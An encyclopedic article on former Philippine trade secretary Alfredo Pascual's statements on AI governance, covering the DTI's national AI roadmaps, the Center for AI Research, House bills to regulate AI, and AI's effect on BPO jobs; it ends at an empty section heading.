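# Alfredo Pascual's public views on AI regulation and governance in the Philippines

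## Pascual's office and Philippine AI policy up to 2024

Alfredo Pascual (born 1948) is a Filipino development banker who served as secretary of trade and industry under President Ferdinand Marcos Jr. from 30 June 2022 to 2 August 2024. The Department of Trade and Industry (DTI) wrote the Philippines' first two national artificial intelligence (AI) plans. The first appeared before Pascual took office, and he launched the second, the National AI Strategy Roadmap 2.0 (NAISR 2.0), a month before he left. The country had no AI law in those years, though some legislators had begun to propose one. Pascual spoke fairly often about what AI could do for Philippine industry, and much less about how it should be regulated.

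Pascual came to AI policy from finance and university administration. From 1989 to 2008 he worked at the Asian Development Bank, a regional lender based in Manila, largely on private investment and infrastructure. From 2011 to 2017 he was president of the University of the Philippines, where he put money into research laboratories. He also headed the Management Association of the Philippines, a business group, and the Institute of Corporate Directors, which campaigns for better corporate governance. The closest he had come to overseeing a technology was in 2010, when he led a citizens' coalition that monitored the country's first nationwide automated election.

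Pascual left office on Friday 2 August 2024, although some accounts give 1 August. The president's communications office announced his resignation on 31 July and said it would take effect on 2 August, as Esguerra reported in *Pascual resigns as Trade chief* (2024). Marcos swore in an undersecretary, Ma. Cristina Roque, as acting secretary on 2 August, according to Gita-Carlos (2024).

### Why the trade department wrote the AI plan

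The DTI both promotes business and regulates it. *EO 133*, a 1987 executive order, makes the department the "primary coordinative, promotive, facilitative and regulatory arm of government" for trade, industry and investment, and directs it to act as a catalyst for private business. Its regulatory work includes consumer protection and product standards, both of which can apply to AI products. Lawyers at the Manila firm Gorriceta Africa Cauton & Saavedra listed those duties in Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2023*, a guide to AI law in different countries.

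The promotional side of the mandate led to an AI strategy. Ramon Lopez, Pascual's predecessor, launched the first roadmap on 5 May 2021. In his launch speech, which the DTI published in full, he presented it as part of the department's industrial strategy and a product of the Philippine Innovation Act, a law meant to encourage innovation by smaller firms. He hoped that data analysis and AI services would become the country's next big export after business process outsourcing (BPO), the call centres and other office services that Filipino workers provide to foreign companies. Rafaelita Aldaba, the undersecretary in charge of innovation, made the same comparison in a staff bulletin from the DTI (2021).

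The DTI also had a defensive motive for the plan. Its *National AI Strategy Roadmap* (2021) cited a McKinsey estimate that machines could take over 48 percent of the work Philippine employees do, the equivalent of 18.2 million jobs. It also cited a projection that AI could raise national output by 12 percent, or 92 billion US dollars, by 2030. Lopez gave this projection in his speech without the roadmap's condition, "provided that favorable actions are taken". The plan was meant to supply those actions.

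From the start, the DTI's reasons included ethics. Its programme for the launch event, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy Roadmap* (2021), covered efficiency, new industries and lost jobs before adding that AI would require governments to deal with data privacy and ethics.

### Three departments and no AI law

Two other departments had strong claims to AI policy. The Department of Information and Communications Technology (DICT) is responsible for digital policy. Republic Act 10844, which created it, makes it the "primary policy, planning, coordinating, implementing, and administrative entity" for the national agenda on information technology, so it could have claimed the AI strategy at least as easily as the DTI. The Department of Science and Technology (DOST) funds research and runs much of it.

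The 2021 roadmap assigned internet access and speed to the DICT, alone or with partners. The DOST and the DICT were to build a national data centre and a shared computing service for researchers. Most of the DTI's tasks concerned companies: business rules, competition, training for employees, and the use of data analysis in industry. Many tasks were assigned to three or four agencies each.

The DOST had its own AI programme. *Advancing National Development through AI* (Peramo, Piedad and de Leon, 2024), written by three researchers at a DOST institute, describes an online store of reusable AI models and a tool that lets people query databases in Filipino, English or a mixture of the two. It places this work under a separate DOST roadmap for AI and information technology and does not mention the DTI's plan, although the DTI was to launch a new version two months later. Law.asia's *Artificial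 intelligence and the law in the Philippines* likewise lists a DOST roadmap for 2022–2028 beside the DTI's. Pascual could therefore speak for a national AI strategy, but not for all of the government's AI work.

No statute or executive order had settled which department should lead, either, according to AECVCCI's *Where does the Philippines stand on AI regulation*. The article was published after Pascual's term, and by then the DOST had taken over the national strategy.

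In May 2023, almost a year into Pascual's term, the Chambers guide reported that the Philippines had no statute mainly about AI, though general laws still applied. The Data Privacy Act of 2012 gives people a right to know when an organisation makes automated decisions with their personal data. The National Privacy Commission, which enforces the act, required organisations that make such decisions to register the systems involved. The Consumer Act covers deceptive claims about AI products, and intellectual property law governs who owns what an AI developer makes. The guide reported finding no published case of a Philippine agency enforcing any of these laws against an AI system. It also noted House Bill 7396, filed in March 2023, which would have created a dedicated AI authority.

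Companies that used AI therefore still had legal duties, but these came from laws written for other purposes. This remained true after Pascual left office. Jose Miguelito Enriquez, a researcher in Singapore, wrote in Fulcrum's *Philippine AI Governance* (2025) that the government had neither passed an AI law nor introduced regulation by executive action.

### The 2021 roadmap

Work on the first roadmap had begun by 2020, when the DTI presented the strategy in *The National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Strategy for the Philippines*. Christopher Monterola and Erika Legara, data scientists at the Asian Institute of Management, supplied research and helped put the plan together. The DTI led nine other government bodies in the work, including the DICT and the DOST.

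The department limited the plan to what it called narrow AI, systems that do one kind of task, such as filtering spam or predicting when a machine will break down. It excluded artificial general intelligence, meaning machines that can learn anything a person can, which it described as hypothetical. The roadmap also came out a year and a half before the public release of ChatGPT. It therefore covers the dangers of lost jobs, misuse of personal data and biased algorithms.

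It has four "dimensions", which hold 42 numbered tasks between them.

| Dimension | Tasks | What they cover |
|---|---|---|
| Digitization and infrastructure | 12 | Faster and cheaper internet, open government data, a national data centre |
| Research and development | 15 | Research with industry, and a national AI research centre led by the private sector |
| Workforce development | 12 | Data skills in schools, graduate programmes, retraining of employees |
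| Regulation | 3 | Fair competition, simpler business rules, an ethics committee |

Regulation is by far the smallest of the four, and two of its three tasks have little to do with restraining AI. One is for agencies to make sure that businesses, especially small ones, can compete freely in a data-driven economy. Another is for them to review business regulations so that companies can launch new products and platforms more easily, which would, if anything, mean lighter rules. The third is to form a committee of academics, human rights lawyers, ethicists and industry experts to limit the misuse of data and algorithms and keep AI from widening inequality.

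In the text around these tasks, the DTI went further. It wrote that algorithms should not learn and spread society's biases, that AI systems should be audited for ethical problems, and that systems which make decisions about people may need to be interpretable. It recommended exploring seven requirements from the European Union, including human oversight, transparency and accountability. It also proposed a "regulatory sandbox", a supervised setting in which companies can try out new products while officials watch the effects on consumers. These were all recommendations, and the department did not draft new legal duties or propose penalties. For oversight of data, it looked to existing regulators. The National Privacy Commission would uphold data protection, and the Philippine Competition Commission would treat data as a competitive asset and regulate its accumulation and exchange.

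It did, however, argue that a clear legal framework for AI would protect Filipinos' rights and encourage companies to adopt the technology responsibly. It acknowledged that the country lacked a complete framework, and it listed legal uncertainty among the barriers to AI adoption. This is a businesslike case for regulation, based on the idea that firms hold back when they cannot tell what the law will require. It is slightly at odds with the three tasks, since none of them would have supplied the missing framework.

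Lopez said very little about regulation in his launch speech. He said it would "protect human rights and put into place equitable AI-activating opportunities", a phrase taken almost word for word from the roadmap, but did not explain which rights were at risk or what an AI-activating opportunity might be. He then spent five paragraphs on the planned research centre. He said more about employment, and asked Filipinos to treat the fear of mass job losses as an opening for new and better-paid work.

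The roadmap also called for an AI Council of government, industry and academic members to oversee the roadmap's implementation. Marcos created a National AI Council in November 2026, more than two years after Pascual's departure, through an executive order that also adopted a governance framework. The council reports to the president (Newsbytes.PH, *Marcos Jr. issues EO creating AI council to oversee PH policy, infra*, 2026), and the executive secretary chairs it rather than the trade secretary.

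Pascual kept this structure when he became secretary almost fourteen months after the launch. He presented the same four dimensions, including regulation, at a meeting with Silicon Valley companies in November 2023, according to SunStar's *DTI underscores AI's role in transforming PH econ*. The 2024 roadmap also builds on them. Because he was presenting a plan that his department had written under someone else, his mention of regulation on such occasions is weak evidence of a personal view, and what he chose to add to the four dimensions is better evidence.

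### The record of his statements

Pascual's views are recorded in a few kinds of source, some of which are better evidence than others. A prepared speech gives the most coherent account of a position, and he delivered one at the launch of NAISR 2.0. Staff often draft ministers' speeches, so the wording may not be his, but he spoke on the government's behalf.

DTI press releases are the largest group and need more care, because they mix short quotations with much paraphrase. The SunStar piece, which ends with the letters "PR", is one of them. It quotes Pascual directly only on government and business sharing the work of training people. The four dimensions, and the assurance that AI would augment labour and not replace it, appear only in the department's summary. That summary shows what the DTI wanted readers to take from the meeting, and probably the substance of what Pascual said, but its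 exact wording can't be treated as his. Even direct quotations may come from a press officer. One appeared in a statement that the DTI issued before the 2024 launch.

Remarks to reporters are less rehearsed than speeches and can show what was on Pascual's mind once the speech was over, but they are brief, and reporters choose which parts to print. At that same launch, he told journalists that he wanted the new Center for AI Research (CAIR) to earn revenue, according to the Philippine News Agency (2024), the government's news service. Budget hearings are similar, except that senators steer the conversation towards money. At a hearing in October 2023, Aldaba said that the research centre still had no funding in the proposed 2024 budget, according to the Inquirer's *DTI’s AI research hub still unfunded in 2024 nat'l budget, says exec* (2023).

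His main statements on AI as secretary, in order of date, are these:

- 3 October 2023: comments on the planned research centre at a Senate hearing on the DTI's budget, which GMA News covered.
- 7–9 November 2023: a message on the ethical use of AI for the AI Asia Expo, in a press release from the DTI.
- 15 November 2023: a presentation to technology companies in San Francisco, at a meeting that he and Marcos led. The Philippine News Agency's *DTI explores AI power to transform Philippine economy* (2023) also covers it.
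- June 2024: remarks on a visit to Singapore's Smart Nation Group, in Manila Bulletin's *Pascual eyes AI collaboration with Singapore's Smart Nation Group*.
- 3 July 2024: the keynote speech at the launch of NAISR 2.0 and CAIR, with a press release from the DTI and remarks to reporters on the same day.

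## Pascual's case for developing AI under ethical principles

Pascual made his fullest economic case for AI on 8 March 2024, in a short speech to Connected Women, an organisation that trains Filipino women for online work. He said that AI would make businesses more efficient and open new markets, and that ordinary people would share in the gains. He argued that by taking a leading role, the Philippines could attract foreign investment and become "a hub for innovation and talent". His everyday examples included health advice through an app and better traffic management. The full text, published by the DTI (2024), contains nothing about regulation, ethics or harm from AI.

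Pascual offered few figures for this case, and most concerned demand for AI in general. In his keynote at the launch of NAISR 2.0, he cited McKinsey's estimate that generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, could be worth 2.6 to 4.4 trillion US dollars a year. The full text of the keynote does not appear to be public, so the source for this is a speech by Arsenio Balisacan, then the economic planning secretary, who repeated the estimate at the event and noted that Pascual had already mentioned it (*Message of Support*, 2024). Pascual also told reporters that day that the largest organisations in Asia and the Pacific would put more than half of their technology budgets into AI in 2025, a forecast from the research firm International Data Corporation (Philippine News Agency, 2024).

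Pascual said less about why the Philippines in particular would benefit. In San Francisco in November 2023, he told technology companies that the country was positioning itself as a "Center of Excellence in Artificial Intelligence" and mentioned more than 50 startups that used AI, according to a Philippine News Agency report based on a DTI news release. Fifty startups is a modest base for a regional centre. He also told the companies that 83 percent of Southeast Asian countries were developing AI strategies, so the Philippines could expect plenty of competition.

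The case therefore depends on what the government would do to improve the country's chances. Pascual talked most about skills. Pascual (2023) told a conference on training that digital skills were "a matter of survival for companies", and described skills frameworks meant to give employers, workers and schools common terms for what each job requires. The first three industry-specific frameworks covered logistics, game development and animation. He urged companies to share the work of training, and did so again in San Francisco. The agreement with Connected Women took the same approach, with joint work on online skills, cybersecurity and AI education.

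NAISR 2.0 also made it a priority to raise the Philippines' spending on research and development from 0.30 percent of national output to the 1 percent that UNESCO recommends, according to a press release the DTI (2024) issued two days after the launch. In that release, Pascual said the roadmap's success depended on a "whole-of-nation approach", with government, industry, universities and civil society working together.

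Pascual seems to have assumed that missing out on AI was the greater danger for the Philippines. That is a reasonable worry for a country that sells office services abroad and does not build the leading AI models. But he never weighed this danger against the harm that badly governed AI might do, so his economic case alone does not show how much regulation he would have accepted.

### What he meant by ethical AI

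Pascual addressed governance most directly in a speech about business ethics at a book launch held by the Financial Executives Institute of the Philippines (FINEX), an association of finance professionals. He had contributed an article to the book, and the DTI released his remarks on 29 November 2022. He argued that even well-written laws cannot settle every dilemma, so businesses and officials need ethical principles for cases the law does not cover.

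He then applied this to AI, saying that the DTI was developing a governance framework "guided by the principle of 'ethics first'". He said trustworthy AI should be ethical as well as lawful and robust. The European Commission's expert group on AI published this definition in 2019, and the DTI's 2021 roadmap had already borrowed from European principles. He said the country needed the framework to get the most out of AI.

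Pascual reported that some of the people the DTI consulted had worried that officials might use the framework to regulate AI "prematurely". He replied that in many parts of the world, such as the European Union and the United Kingdom, questions of regulation were "no longer about 'if' or 'when' but 'how'". But he added that governance is "much broader than government regulation or government itself", and he called for AI practitioners to develop a code of conduct in parallel, "for a progressive industry regulation".

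Pascual's position on regulation is unclear in this passage. He accepted that regulation was coming in other countries, but did not say that the Philippines should pass a law. "Progressive industry regulation" could mean rules that the industry writes for itself, or government rules that tighten over time. He probably meant that principles and a professional code would come first and that the state might add to them later. His argument about the gaps in the law is a sound reason to have ethics in addition to law, but not to do without binding rules where a harm is clear enough for a statute to describe.

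A year later, at the AI Asia Expo in Manila, he spoke more loosely. He said AI "does not replace; it empowers" and could advance the country through "responsible integration, collaboration, and ethical considerations". The DTI (2023) said his message was about the importance of using AI ethically, but the first quotation it gave described AI as a tool that "uplifts" and "augments". The British ambassador, Laure Beaufils, was more direct at the same event, warning of bad outcomes if AI lacked transparency and ethics.

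In its report on the Expo, the DTI also referred to the government's commitment to "promote and regulate responsible AI use". The wording is the department's, not Pascual's, and introduced a memorandum that Undersecretary Aldaba signed with the Analytics Association of the Philippines. The memorandum is an agreement to collaborate and creates no legal duties for companies that use AI.

Pascual named one specific harm, the loss of jobs to automation. Crismundo (2023), in *Upskilling necessary to avoid job shedding from automation*, reported that he wanted to prevent it through training. He came closest to stating a duty in the FINEX speech, when he said that "developers and stakeholders must be cognizant" of AI's economic, political and social effects. It is unclear whether he meant the developers of AI or the people drafting the framework. He did not name an enforcer for AI rules or a penalty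 for breaking them in any of his known statements.

Pascual could have been more specific, because his department's 2021 roadmap had discussed biased algorithms and the misuse of personal data. At a forum in June 2025, Erika Legara, whom the DTI chose to run its AI research centre, listed "discrimination, misinformation, exclusion" as the harms of ungoverned AI, according to the Philippine Institute for Development Studies' *AI without rules can harm the public, experts warn*.

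Pascual did attach some meaning to the words "responsible" and "ethical". At the launch of NAISR 2.0 he promised AI solutions that were "inclusive and beneficial to all", and he often spoke of inclusive development. He seems to have meant mainly that AI should help people in their work, that its benefits should spread widely, and that its developers should think about the consequences. These are policy aims, and a company could not easily tell from them whether it was complying.

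### The governance part of NAISR 2.0

The roadmap that Pascual launched on 3 July 2024 was more specific than he was, but it is department policy and can't be read as his personal view. The DTI kept the four dimensions of the 2021 plan and gave the one called "regulation" a new name, "AI governance and ethics". OECD's *National AI Strategy Roadmap 2.0 (NAISR 2.0)* (2026), an entry in a database of national AI policies, summarises its two main proposals:

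- **A governance framework.** The DTI would develop it with the National Privacy Commission, the Intellectual Property Office and the Philippine Competition Commission, and the government would keep revising it as the technology changed.
- **An expert committee.** Specialists in AI and data ethics would oversee the use of AI, ensure compliance and provide guidance on regulation.

The OECD's summary mentions no power to inspect AI systems, demand documents, order changes or impose fines, although "ensure compliance" suggests enforcement. The roadmap could not have created such powers by itself, because a department's plan is not a law and legal penalties need a basis in statute. It is also unclear what companies would have to comply with, because the framework did not yet exist. The most likely arrangement is an advisory committee, with the three agencies enforcing the privacy, intellectual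 property and competition laws they already administered. Even so, this was a broader role than the 2021 plan gave its ethics committee.

The DTI still wanted to make business easier. *Transforming the Philippine Education Landscape through AI and Data Science* (2025), a presentation by Sebastian Ibañez, the deputy head of the research centre, lists the agencies responsible for each of the roadmap's seven goals. One group presumably covers governance, since it includes the competition and intellectual property offices. It also includes the Anti-Red Tape Authority, whose job is to simplify government procedures. The slide summarises the governance goal as building an AI ecosystem "conscience".

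As in 2021, the department counted unclear rules among the obstacles to AI adoption. Its press release about the launch mentioned uncertainty over regulation and legal frameworks, which the OECD's summary links to intellectual property and deepfakes. The DTI's talk of a framework suggests resolving this uncertainty through a clear law rather than a promise not to regulate, though the department did not commit to legislation.

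Balisacan said at the launch that limited internal capacity made it hard for public institutions to oversee and regulate AI, and he offered his agency's help in developing legal and regulatory frameworks. Pascual's known remarks don't mention this capacity problem. He had said in November 2022 that the DTI was developing a governance framework, but twenty months later the department's new roadmap still called for one.

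### The evidence that he put innovation first

Pascual's preference for innovation over regulation is an inference from what he emphasised. He is not known to have said that innovation should come before regulation, or that heavy regulation would hold AI back.

A fair amount of evidence supports this view. Pascual gave an entire speech on AI to Connected Women without mentioning rules. In a statement that the DTI (2024) issued the day before the roadmap's launch, he looked forward to a future "where innovation thrives, businesses flourish", and did not mention limits. When he did discuss governance at length, in 2022, he moved quickly from government regulation to a code of conduct for practitioners. He made concrete promises about training, research and investment, but only general ones about ethics.

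However, most of these occasions called for promotion. A trade secretary meeting investors in San Francisco will talk about opportunity whatever he thinks of regulation, so his silence there is weak evidence. The FINEX speech also counts against the inference, because Pascual could easily have agreed that regulation would be premature but instead said that the question had become how to regulate AI. By contrast, Ivan John Uy, then head of the DICT, explicitly warned in January 2025 that overregulation could stifle technological progress, as the Inquirer reported in *DICT chief* (2025).

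The evidence suggests that Pascual gave far more attention to developing AI than to controlling it, and that he probably preferred to begin with principles and a professional code. It does not show that he opposed binding rules. The statements cited here all date from his time in office, when he was speaking for the government, and he may have thought or said something different since.

### The Center for AI Research

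The research centre was Pascual's most concrete AI project, and he announced its opening twice. In August 2022 he told foreign chambers of commerce that it would open on 9 September. It would promote the use of AI, prepare workers for future jobs and attract research by multinational companies, according to *PH AI research center to open in September* (2022), a report reprinted by the European chamber (ECCP). On 9 September the DTI signed a memorandum with UnionBank, a Philippine bank, and Global Learning Solutions, a training partner. Ochave reported that UnionBank agreed to house the centre for free on its campus in Laguna, south of Manila.

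The memorandum recorded only the partners' intent to set up and run a centre. But Pascual told the skills conference in February 2023 that "we launched" it the previous September, calling it a hub where data scientists could work together. In October 2023 the centre was still unfunded in the proposed budget. The DTI launched CAIR as the country's first AI hub on 3 July 2024, this time with a named team and a budget.

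The centre's budget was 70 million pesos for two years, roughly 1.2 million US dollars at the time. Pascual told reporters that it would begin in the DTI's offices in Makati, Metro Manila, and later move to a planned innovation site at the University of the Philippines, which he had once headed. It would take research contracts from companies and other clients. He wanted it to complete two projects for the government and two for industry, and to start earning money, in the remaining six months of 2024. Eventually the revenue would cover its costs, "so we can minimize the subsidy that we require from the government".

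This was an ambitious target for a new centre. In its launch release, the DTI named six specialists, led by Legara, who had helped prepare the 2021 roadmap. They were to test generative AI tools from Amazon Web Services, first for healthcare and then for agriculture, and to work on problems such as urban planning and disaster resilience. Pascual called the centre a "game-changer" that would make the Philippines a leader in AI research. He described its job as building and selling useful AI, and gave it no role in checking whether other organisations' systems were safe or fair.

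### What became of the centre and the roadmap

CAIR stayed with the DTI for less than eight months. On 20 February 2025, the Department of Education (DepEd) reopened it as the Education Center for AI Research (E-CAIR), which a DepEd press release (2025) presented as a continuation of CAIR's work. According to Chi (2025), in *'This is the future': DepEd sets up AI hub*, the education secretary, Sonny Angara, told reporters that the centre had been under the DTI but that "it seems like it's no longer a priority under the current administration". Marcos was still president, so Angara may have meant the DTI's new leadership. This was his impression, and the DTI did help with the move. *DTI, DepEd Launch AI Program to Modernize Education* (Daily Guardian, 2025) reports that Pascual's successor, Cristina Roque, handed over ten powerful computers in April 2025 so that DepEd could take full charge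 by June.

Legara and Ibañez moved with the centre, but its work changed. The seven projects that Ibañez presented in June 2025 were all for schools, and included tools to screen pupils for stunted growth and disabilities, maps of natural hazards near schools, and analysis of government subsidies for pupils. The centre's stated aims still included making the Philippines a "premier destination for AI-driven innovation", almost the words Pascual had used at the launch. E-CAIR was still operating in December 2025, when Angara spoke at its year-end gathering, according to Manila Bulletin's *Inside DepEd's AI initiative* (2025). Pascual's plan for the centre to fund itself through contract research was never properly tested, because the transfer came long before the two years of funding were due to run out.

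The DOST took the lead on national strategy. By April 2025 it had proposed its own plan, the National AI Strategy for the Philippines, which its secretary, Renato Solidum Jr., described in a speech (DOST, 2025). On 26 February 2026 it opened the National AI Center for Research and Innovation. DOST-ASTI's *Launch of the National Artificial Intelligence Center for Research and Innovation* (2026) describes the centre as coordinating research priorities and standards, providing shared computing power, and running AI tools that other agencies can adopt. The centre was to be the country's central hub for AI research, a role that NAISR 2.0 had given to CAIR.

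Solidum said at the opening that AI efforts in the Philippines had been "opportunistic rather than orchestrated", with no single institution to align them. GMA News' *DOST launches AI research hub, says PH not behind in AI adaptation* also quotes him as saying that governance frameworks had "yet to catch up with the pace of the technology". He did not single out the DTI, and some of the scattered projects were his own department's. Pascual had called for a whole-of-nation approach in 2024, but by Solidum's account the country did not yet have one.

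As far as is known, NAISR 2.0 was never publicly withdrawn. The Philippines' official contact added it to the OECD's database in April 2026, when the DOST's strategy was already in place. By then, the DTI still took part in AI policy but no longer led it. A 2026 United Nations Development Programme article, *Turning AI into a Force for Competitiveness in the Philippines*, describes a policy drive led by the DOST and names the DTI among the other departments involved.

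The governance framework passed to another body, the Department of Economy, Planning, and Development, which had succeeded Balisacan's agency. In 2026 the department was consulting on what the Inquirer called the country's first AI governance framework (*Philippine AI governance framework set for rollout*, 2026), so the one Pascual had spoken of in 2022 had evidently not been finished. The planning secretary is also vice chair of the AI council that Marcos created in November 2026 through Executive Order 131. The same order adopted a framework that covers ethics and principles, standards and assurance, a risk-based policy toolkit, and supporting resources, Newsbytes.PH reported. Pascual had spoken about the ethics and the resources, but hardly at all about standards or how to check that AI systems met them.

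## The bills in Congress and the case for binding rules

While the DTI was preparing its second roadmap, several members of the House of Representatives were trying to regulate AI by statute. Robert Ace Barbers, a congressman from Surigao del Norte in the southern Philippines, introduced House Bill 7396 on 1 March 2023. In the bill's explanatory note, which Cruz quoted in *Bill seeks development, regulation of AI technology*, Barbers, much like Pascual, wrote that AI could raise productivity, improve public services and drive growth. But he added that its rapid progress brought risks that the country had to address.

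Barbers thought this required a new regulator. In 2024 he said that Filipinos had to embrace AI "because we cannot avoid it", and acknowledged that the DOST, the Department of Education and the University of the Philippines had written AI policies or were working on them. But he complained that no national agency regulated AI "in a strategic and/or systematic manner", according to Andrade in *Lawmaker seeks AI ‘super regulator’*. Pascual had spoken of a governance framework and a professional code, but not of an agency to enforce them.

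### What House Bill 7396 would have done

The bill would have created the Artificial Intelligence Development Authority (AIDA) under the Office of the President. AIDA would have written the national AI strategy, promoted research, supported AI companies and improved workers' skills, as the Inquirer reported in *Philippine AI Bill Proposes Agency for Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The DTI was already doing much of this through its roadmap. AIDA would also have regulated the companies it supported, just as the DTI both promotes and regulates trade.

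Bernadette Barbers, who represents the same district, refiled the proposal as House Bill 73 on 30 June 2025. Policy Observatory's *HB 00073* (2025) gives the full text. It describes AIDA's purpose in the same words as the earlier bill, which is quoted in ABS-CBN's *Govt agencies back creation of body to develop, regulate AI*. The 2025 text is therefore a good guide to both versions, though some details may differ.

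House Bill 73 would require organisations that develop or deploy AI to register with AIDA, which would set licensing and certification requirements for them. Failing to register would be a violation. AIDA could investigate and penalise breaches of its standards, and it would handle complaints from the public. The bill does not sort AI systems by risk, so unless AIDA wrote exemptions, a shop that used a customer-service chatbot would have to register just as a hospital that used AI to diagnose cancer would.

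According to the bill's explanatory note, organisations would have to assess risks before deploying AI and explain the decisions their systems made, but no section of the bill imposes these duties directly. Much would depend on AIDA, which would write a strategy that included requirements for impact assessments and transparency. For penalties, the bill refers to "existing laws", none of which was written to punish breaches of AI ethics principles. Espinosa, a lawyer, made a similar criticism of House Bill 7396 in the Manila Times column *AI regulation underway in Congress*, noting that it lacked specific provisions to put regulation into operation. Espinosa still welcomed the bill because existing laws covered too few uses of AI.

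Four of the seven agencies with ex-officio seats on the board proposed in House Bill 73 deal with crime, intelligence or defence. The DOST would chair the board, with the DICT as vice chair. The bill does not name the DTI as a member, although the board could include other offices "as may be necessary".

Representative Keith Micah Tan filed House Bill 7913 in May 2023. Its "AI Bill of Rights" included rights to privacy, protection from algorithmic discrimination, and a remedy or a way to opt out of AI systems, as Enriquez noted in Fulcrum. The bill would also have created an advisory council under the DOST and a separate board to regulate AI, and penalized people who used AI in ways that caused unjustifiable harm, according to GMA News' *Congress urged to pass national AI policy*.

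### Where Pascual and the DTI stood

Pascual took no known public position on either bill, and the DTI's position is unclear. At a House committee hearing on 6 May 2024, several agencies said they agreed with House Bill 7396. ABS-CBN named the DICT and the departments of justice, education, agriculture, and the interior, "among other agencies". The DTI may have been one of the others, but the ABS-CBN report does not confirm this. No DTI position paper on the bill appears to be public.

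The DTI had some reason to be wary of the bill. It was two months from launching NAISR 2.0, and the bill would have made a new authority responsible for the national strategy. This is not evidence that the department opposed the bill. Some supporters of the DTI's strategy also wanted legislation. GMA News reported that Eugene Rex Jalao, an engineering professor at the University of the Philippines, told a forum he hoped Congress would adopt the strategy.

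Other speakers at the May hearing raised objections. Monchito Ibrahim, representing an alliance of technology innovators, said it was too early for a new agency. He preferred to strengthen the DICT, which he said had no regulatory power. David Almirol, a DICT undersecretary, said his department would need more money because it had lost its emerging technologies division for lack of funds. Dominic Ligot, a cybersecurity expert, took no side on the new agency but wanted the government to act fast "because crimes are being committed". He also suggested a code of conduct, as Pascual had in 2022.

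Ivan John Uy, the DICT secretary, warned against overregulation almost six months after Pascual left office, and nothing on record shows that Pascual shared that concern. But Uy also said the country needed governance policies to make AI safe and ethical, according to *DICT chief*, and his department had supported House Bill 7396 the year before.

### Whether rules should wait for an industry

Jay Fajardo, executive director of the startup backer Ideaspace Ventures, argued that the Philippines should build its AI capabilities before regulating them. Martinez reported that he told BusinessWorld it made no sense to write rules "for something that doesn't exist". He wanted the government to support AI startups and practitioners first and consider ethical use afterwards.

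This is a reasonable objection to licensing AI developers. Pascual had counted only about 50 Philippine startups that used AI, and a licence could be a burden for a small company. It is a weaker objection to rules on how organisations use AI, because systems built abroad can also harm Filipinos. Even if little AI was developed in the Philippines, many people there used it at work. Martinez cited a 2024 survey by Microsoft and LinkedIn in which 86 percent of Filipino knowledge workers used AI at work, compared with 75 percent worldwide. Only 30 percent of the Filipino users received training in how to use it properly for their role.

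Enriquez argued against delay in Fulcrum in April 2025, when at least six AI bills were waiting in House committees. Individual agencies had begun making their own rules. The election commission, for example, had banned deepfakes meant to spread disinformation in campaigns. Enriquez thought this piecemeal approach could leave agencies with overlapping mandates. He also listed risks that rules on deepfakes would not address, including lost jobs and the national security implications of foreign AI models.

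He also argued that unclear rules could drive investors to other countries, and cited the DTI's own 2021 roadmap on how regulatory uncertainty harms the industry. The department's business reasoning therefore supports early legislation at least as well as it supports waiting. But Enriquez accepted that agencies lacked the technical staff to carry out new laws. That is a stronger reason for caution than Fajardo's, since a licensing authority without qualified staff would delay companies without protecting anyone.

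Ferrer (2026), in *AI legislation taking a wrong turn in the Philippines*, made a newer version of Fajardo's argument. Ferrer wrote that Congress was copying the European Union's AI Act, which suits places that develop advanced AI, while the Philippines mostly uses AI from elsewhere. Ferrer objected to the kind of law Congress was considering, but not to regulation as such, and wrote that deepfakes were already causing harm.

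Pascual's position falls somewhere between Fajardo's and Enriquez's. He said in 2022 that the question in many countries was how to regulate AI, but he never said what would have to happen before the Philippines turned its principles into law.

### Jobs and the BPO industry

According to the DTI's account of his November 2023 meeting with technology companies, Pascual said AI would augment labour, not replace it. The strategy he presented there also aimed to attract large industries that would create jobs.

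Ten months earlier, on 31 January 2023, Senator Risa Hontiveros had asked whether Pascual had a plan "for when more companies invest in AI instead of workers", according to Manila Bulletin's *Hontiveros urges gov't to protect BPO workers amid rise of AI* (2023). She was worried about the BPO industry, which earned about 30 billion US dollars a year, and wanted the DTI to create safeguards for its workers.

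Her specific proposals were fairly mild. She asked the DTI to promote the human care that Filipino workers provide, give industry more influence over what schools teach, and support workplace training. She also agreed with Pascual that education was adapting too slowly. None of her proposals would have stopped a company from replacing its staff, so the two were closer on jobs than the word "safeguards" suggests.

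Some House members wanted legal limits on AI. House Bill 9448 would have prohibited employers from using AI as the primary basis for hiring or dismissing people. In the current Congress, House Bill 13 would prohibit employers from making decisions based only on an AI system's output, according to Policy Observatory's *HB 00013*. The bill also presents AI as a tool for augmenting labour, not replacing it. This would make augmentation, which Pascual had predicted, an aim of the law.

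There was already some evidence against the prediction before he left office. On 26 June 2024, a week before the launch of NAISR 2.0, Labor Secretary Bienvenido Laguesma said that AI was already replacing some Filipino workers, and not only in manual jobs. The Inquirer reported his remarks in *Filipinos losing jobs to AI, says DOLE chief* (2024). Laguesma gave no number and, like Pascual, emphasised training and the prospect of new jobs.

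*Artificial Intelligence and the Philippine Labor Market* (Cucio and Hennig, 2025), a working paper from the International Monetary Fund, later estimated how many jobs were vulnerable. It gave each occupation two scores and matched them to the country's labour force survey of October 2022. The first score measures how much of a job's work AI can do. The second measures how far the job's skill level and social context protect it from replacement.

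About a third of workers were in highly exposed jobs. In 61 percent of those jobs, the second score was also high, which means AI was more likely to help the worker than to take over. The other highly exposed jobs, about 14 percent of the workforce, were at risk of displacement. BPO had the highest proportion of jobs at risk. It employed only about 3 percent of the workforce, but its revenue equalled 7.4 percent of national output in 2023.

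These results partly support Pascual, since augmentation was the more likely outcome in most of the exposed jobs. They count against him in BPO, the industry the DTI had presented as a model for AI exports. However, Cucio and Hennig used the median score to separate high scores from low ones, so 14 percent is the share of workers in a vulnerable category, not a forecast of job losses. They also took their scores from studies published in 2021 and 2023, and AI has become much more capable since then.

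Estimates for BPO alone vary widely. Enriquez cited a possible loss of up to 300,000 jobs, or about 15 percent of the industry, which implies a workforce of two million. Ferrer put the workforce at 1.57 million as of 2023 and cited an International Labour Organization estimate that 89 percent of BPO jobs face a high risk of automation. Both estimates concern what could happen, and the 2023 headcount is too old to show how much AI has changed employment since.

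The government still expects AI to create work. A national masterplan aims for 500,000 jobs and up to US$12 billion in investment, according to Newsbytes.PH's *PH masterplan for AI targets up to $12B in investments, 500K jobs* (2026). A large part of the plan is data centre capacity, and it is unclear how many of the new jobs would suit former call centre workers.

### The Benitez bill

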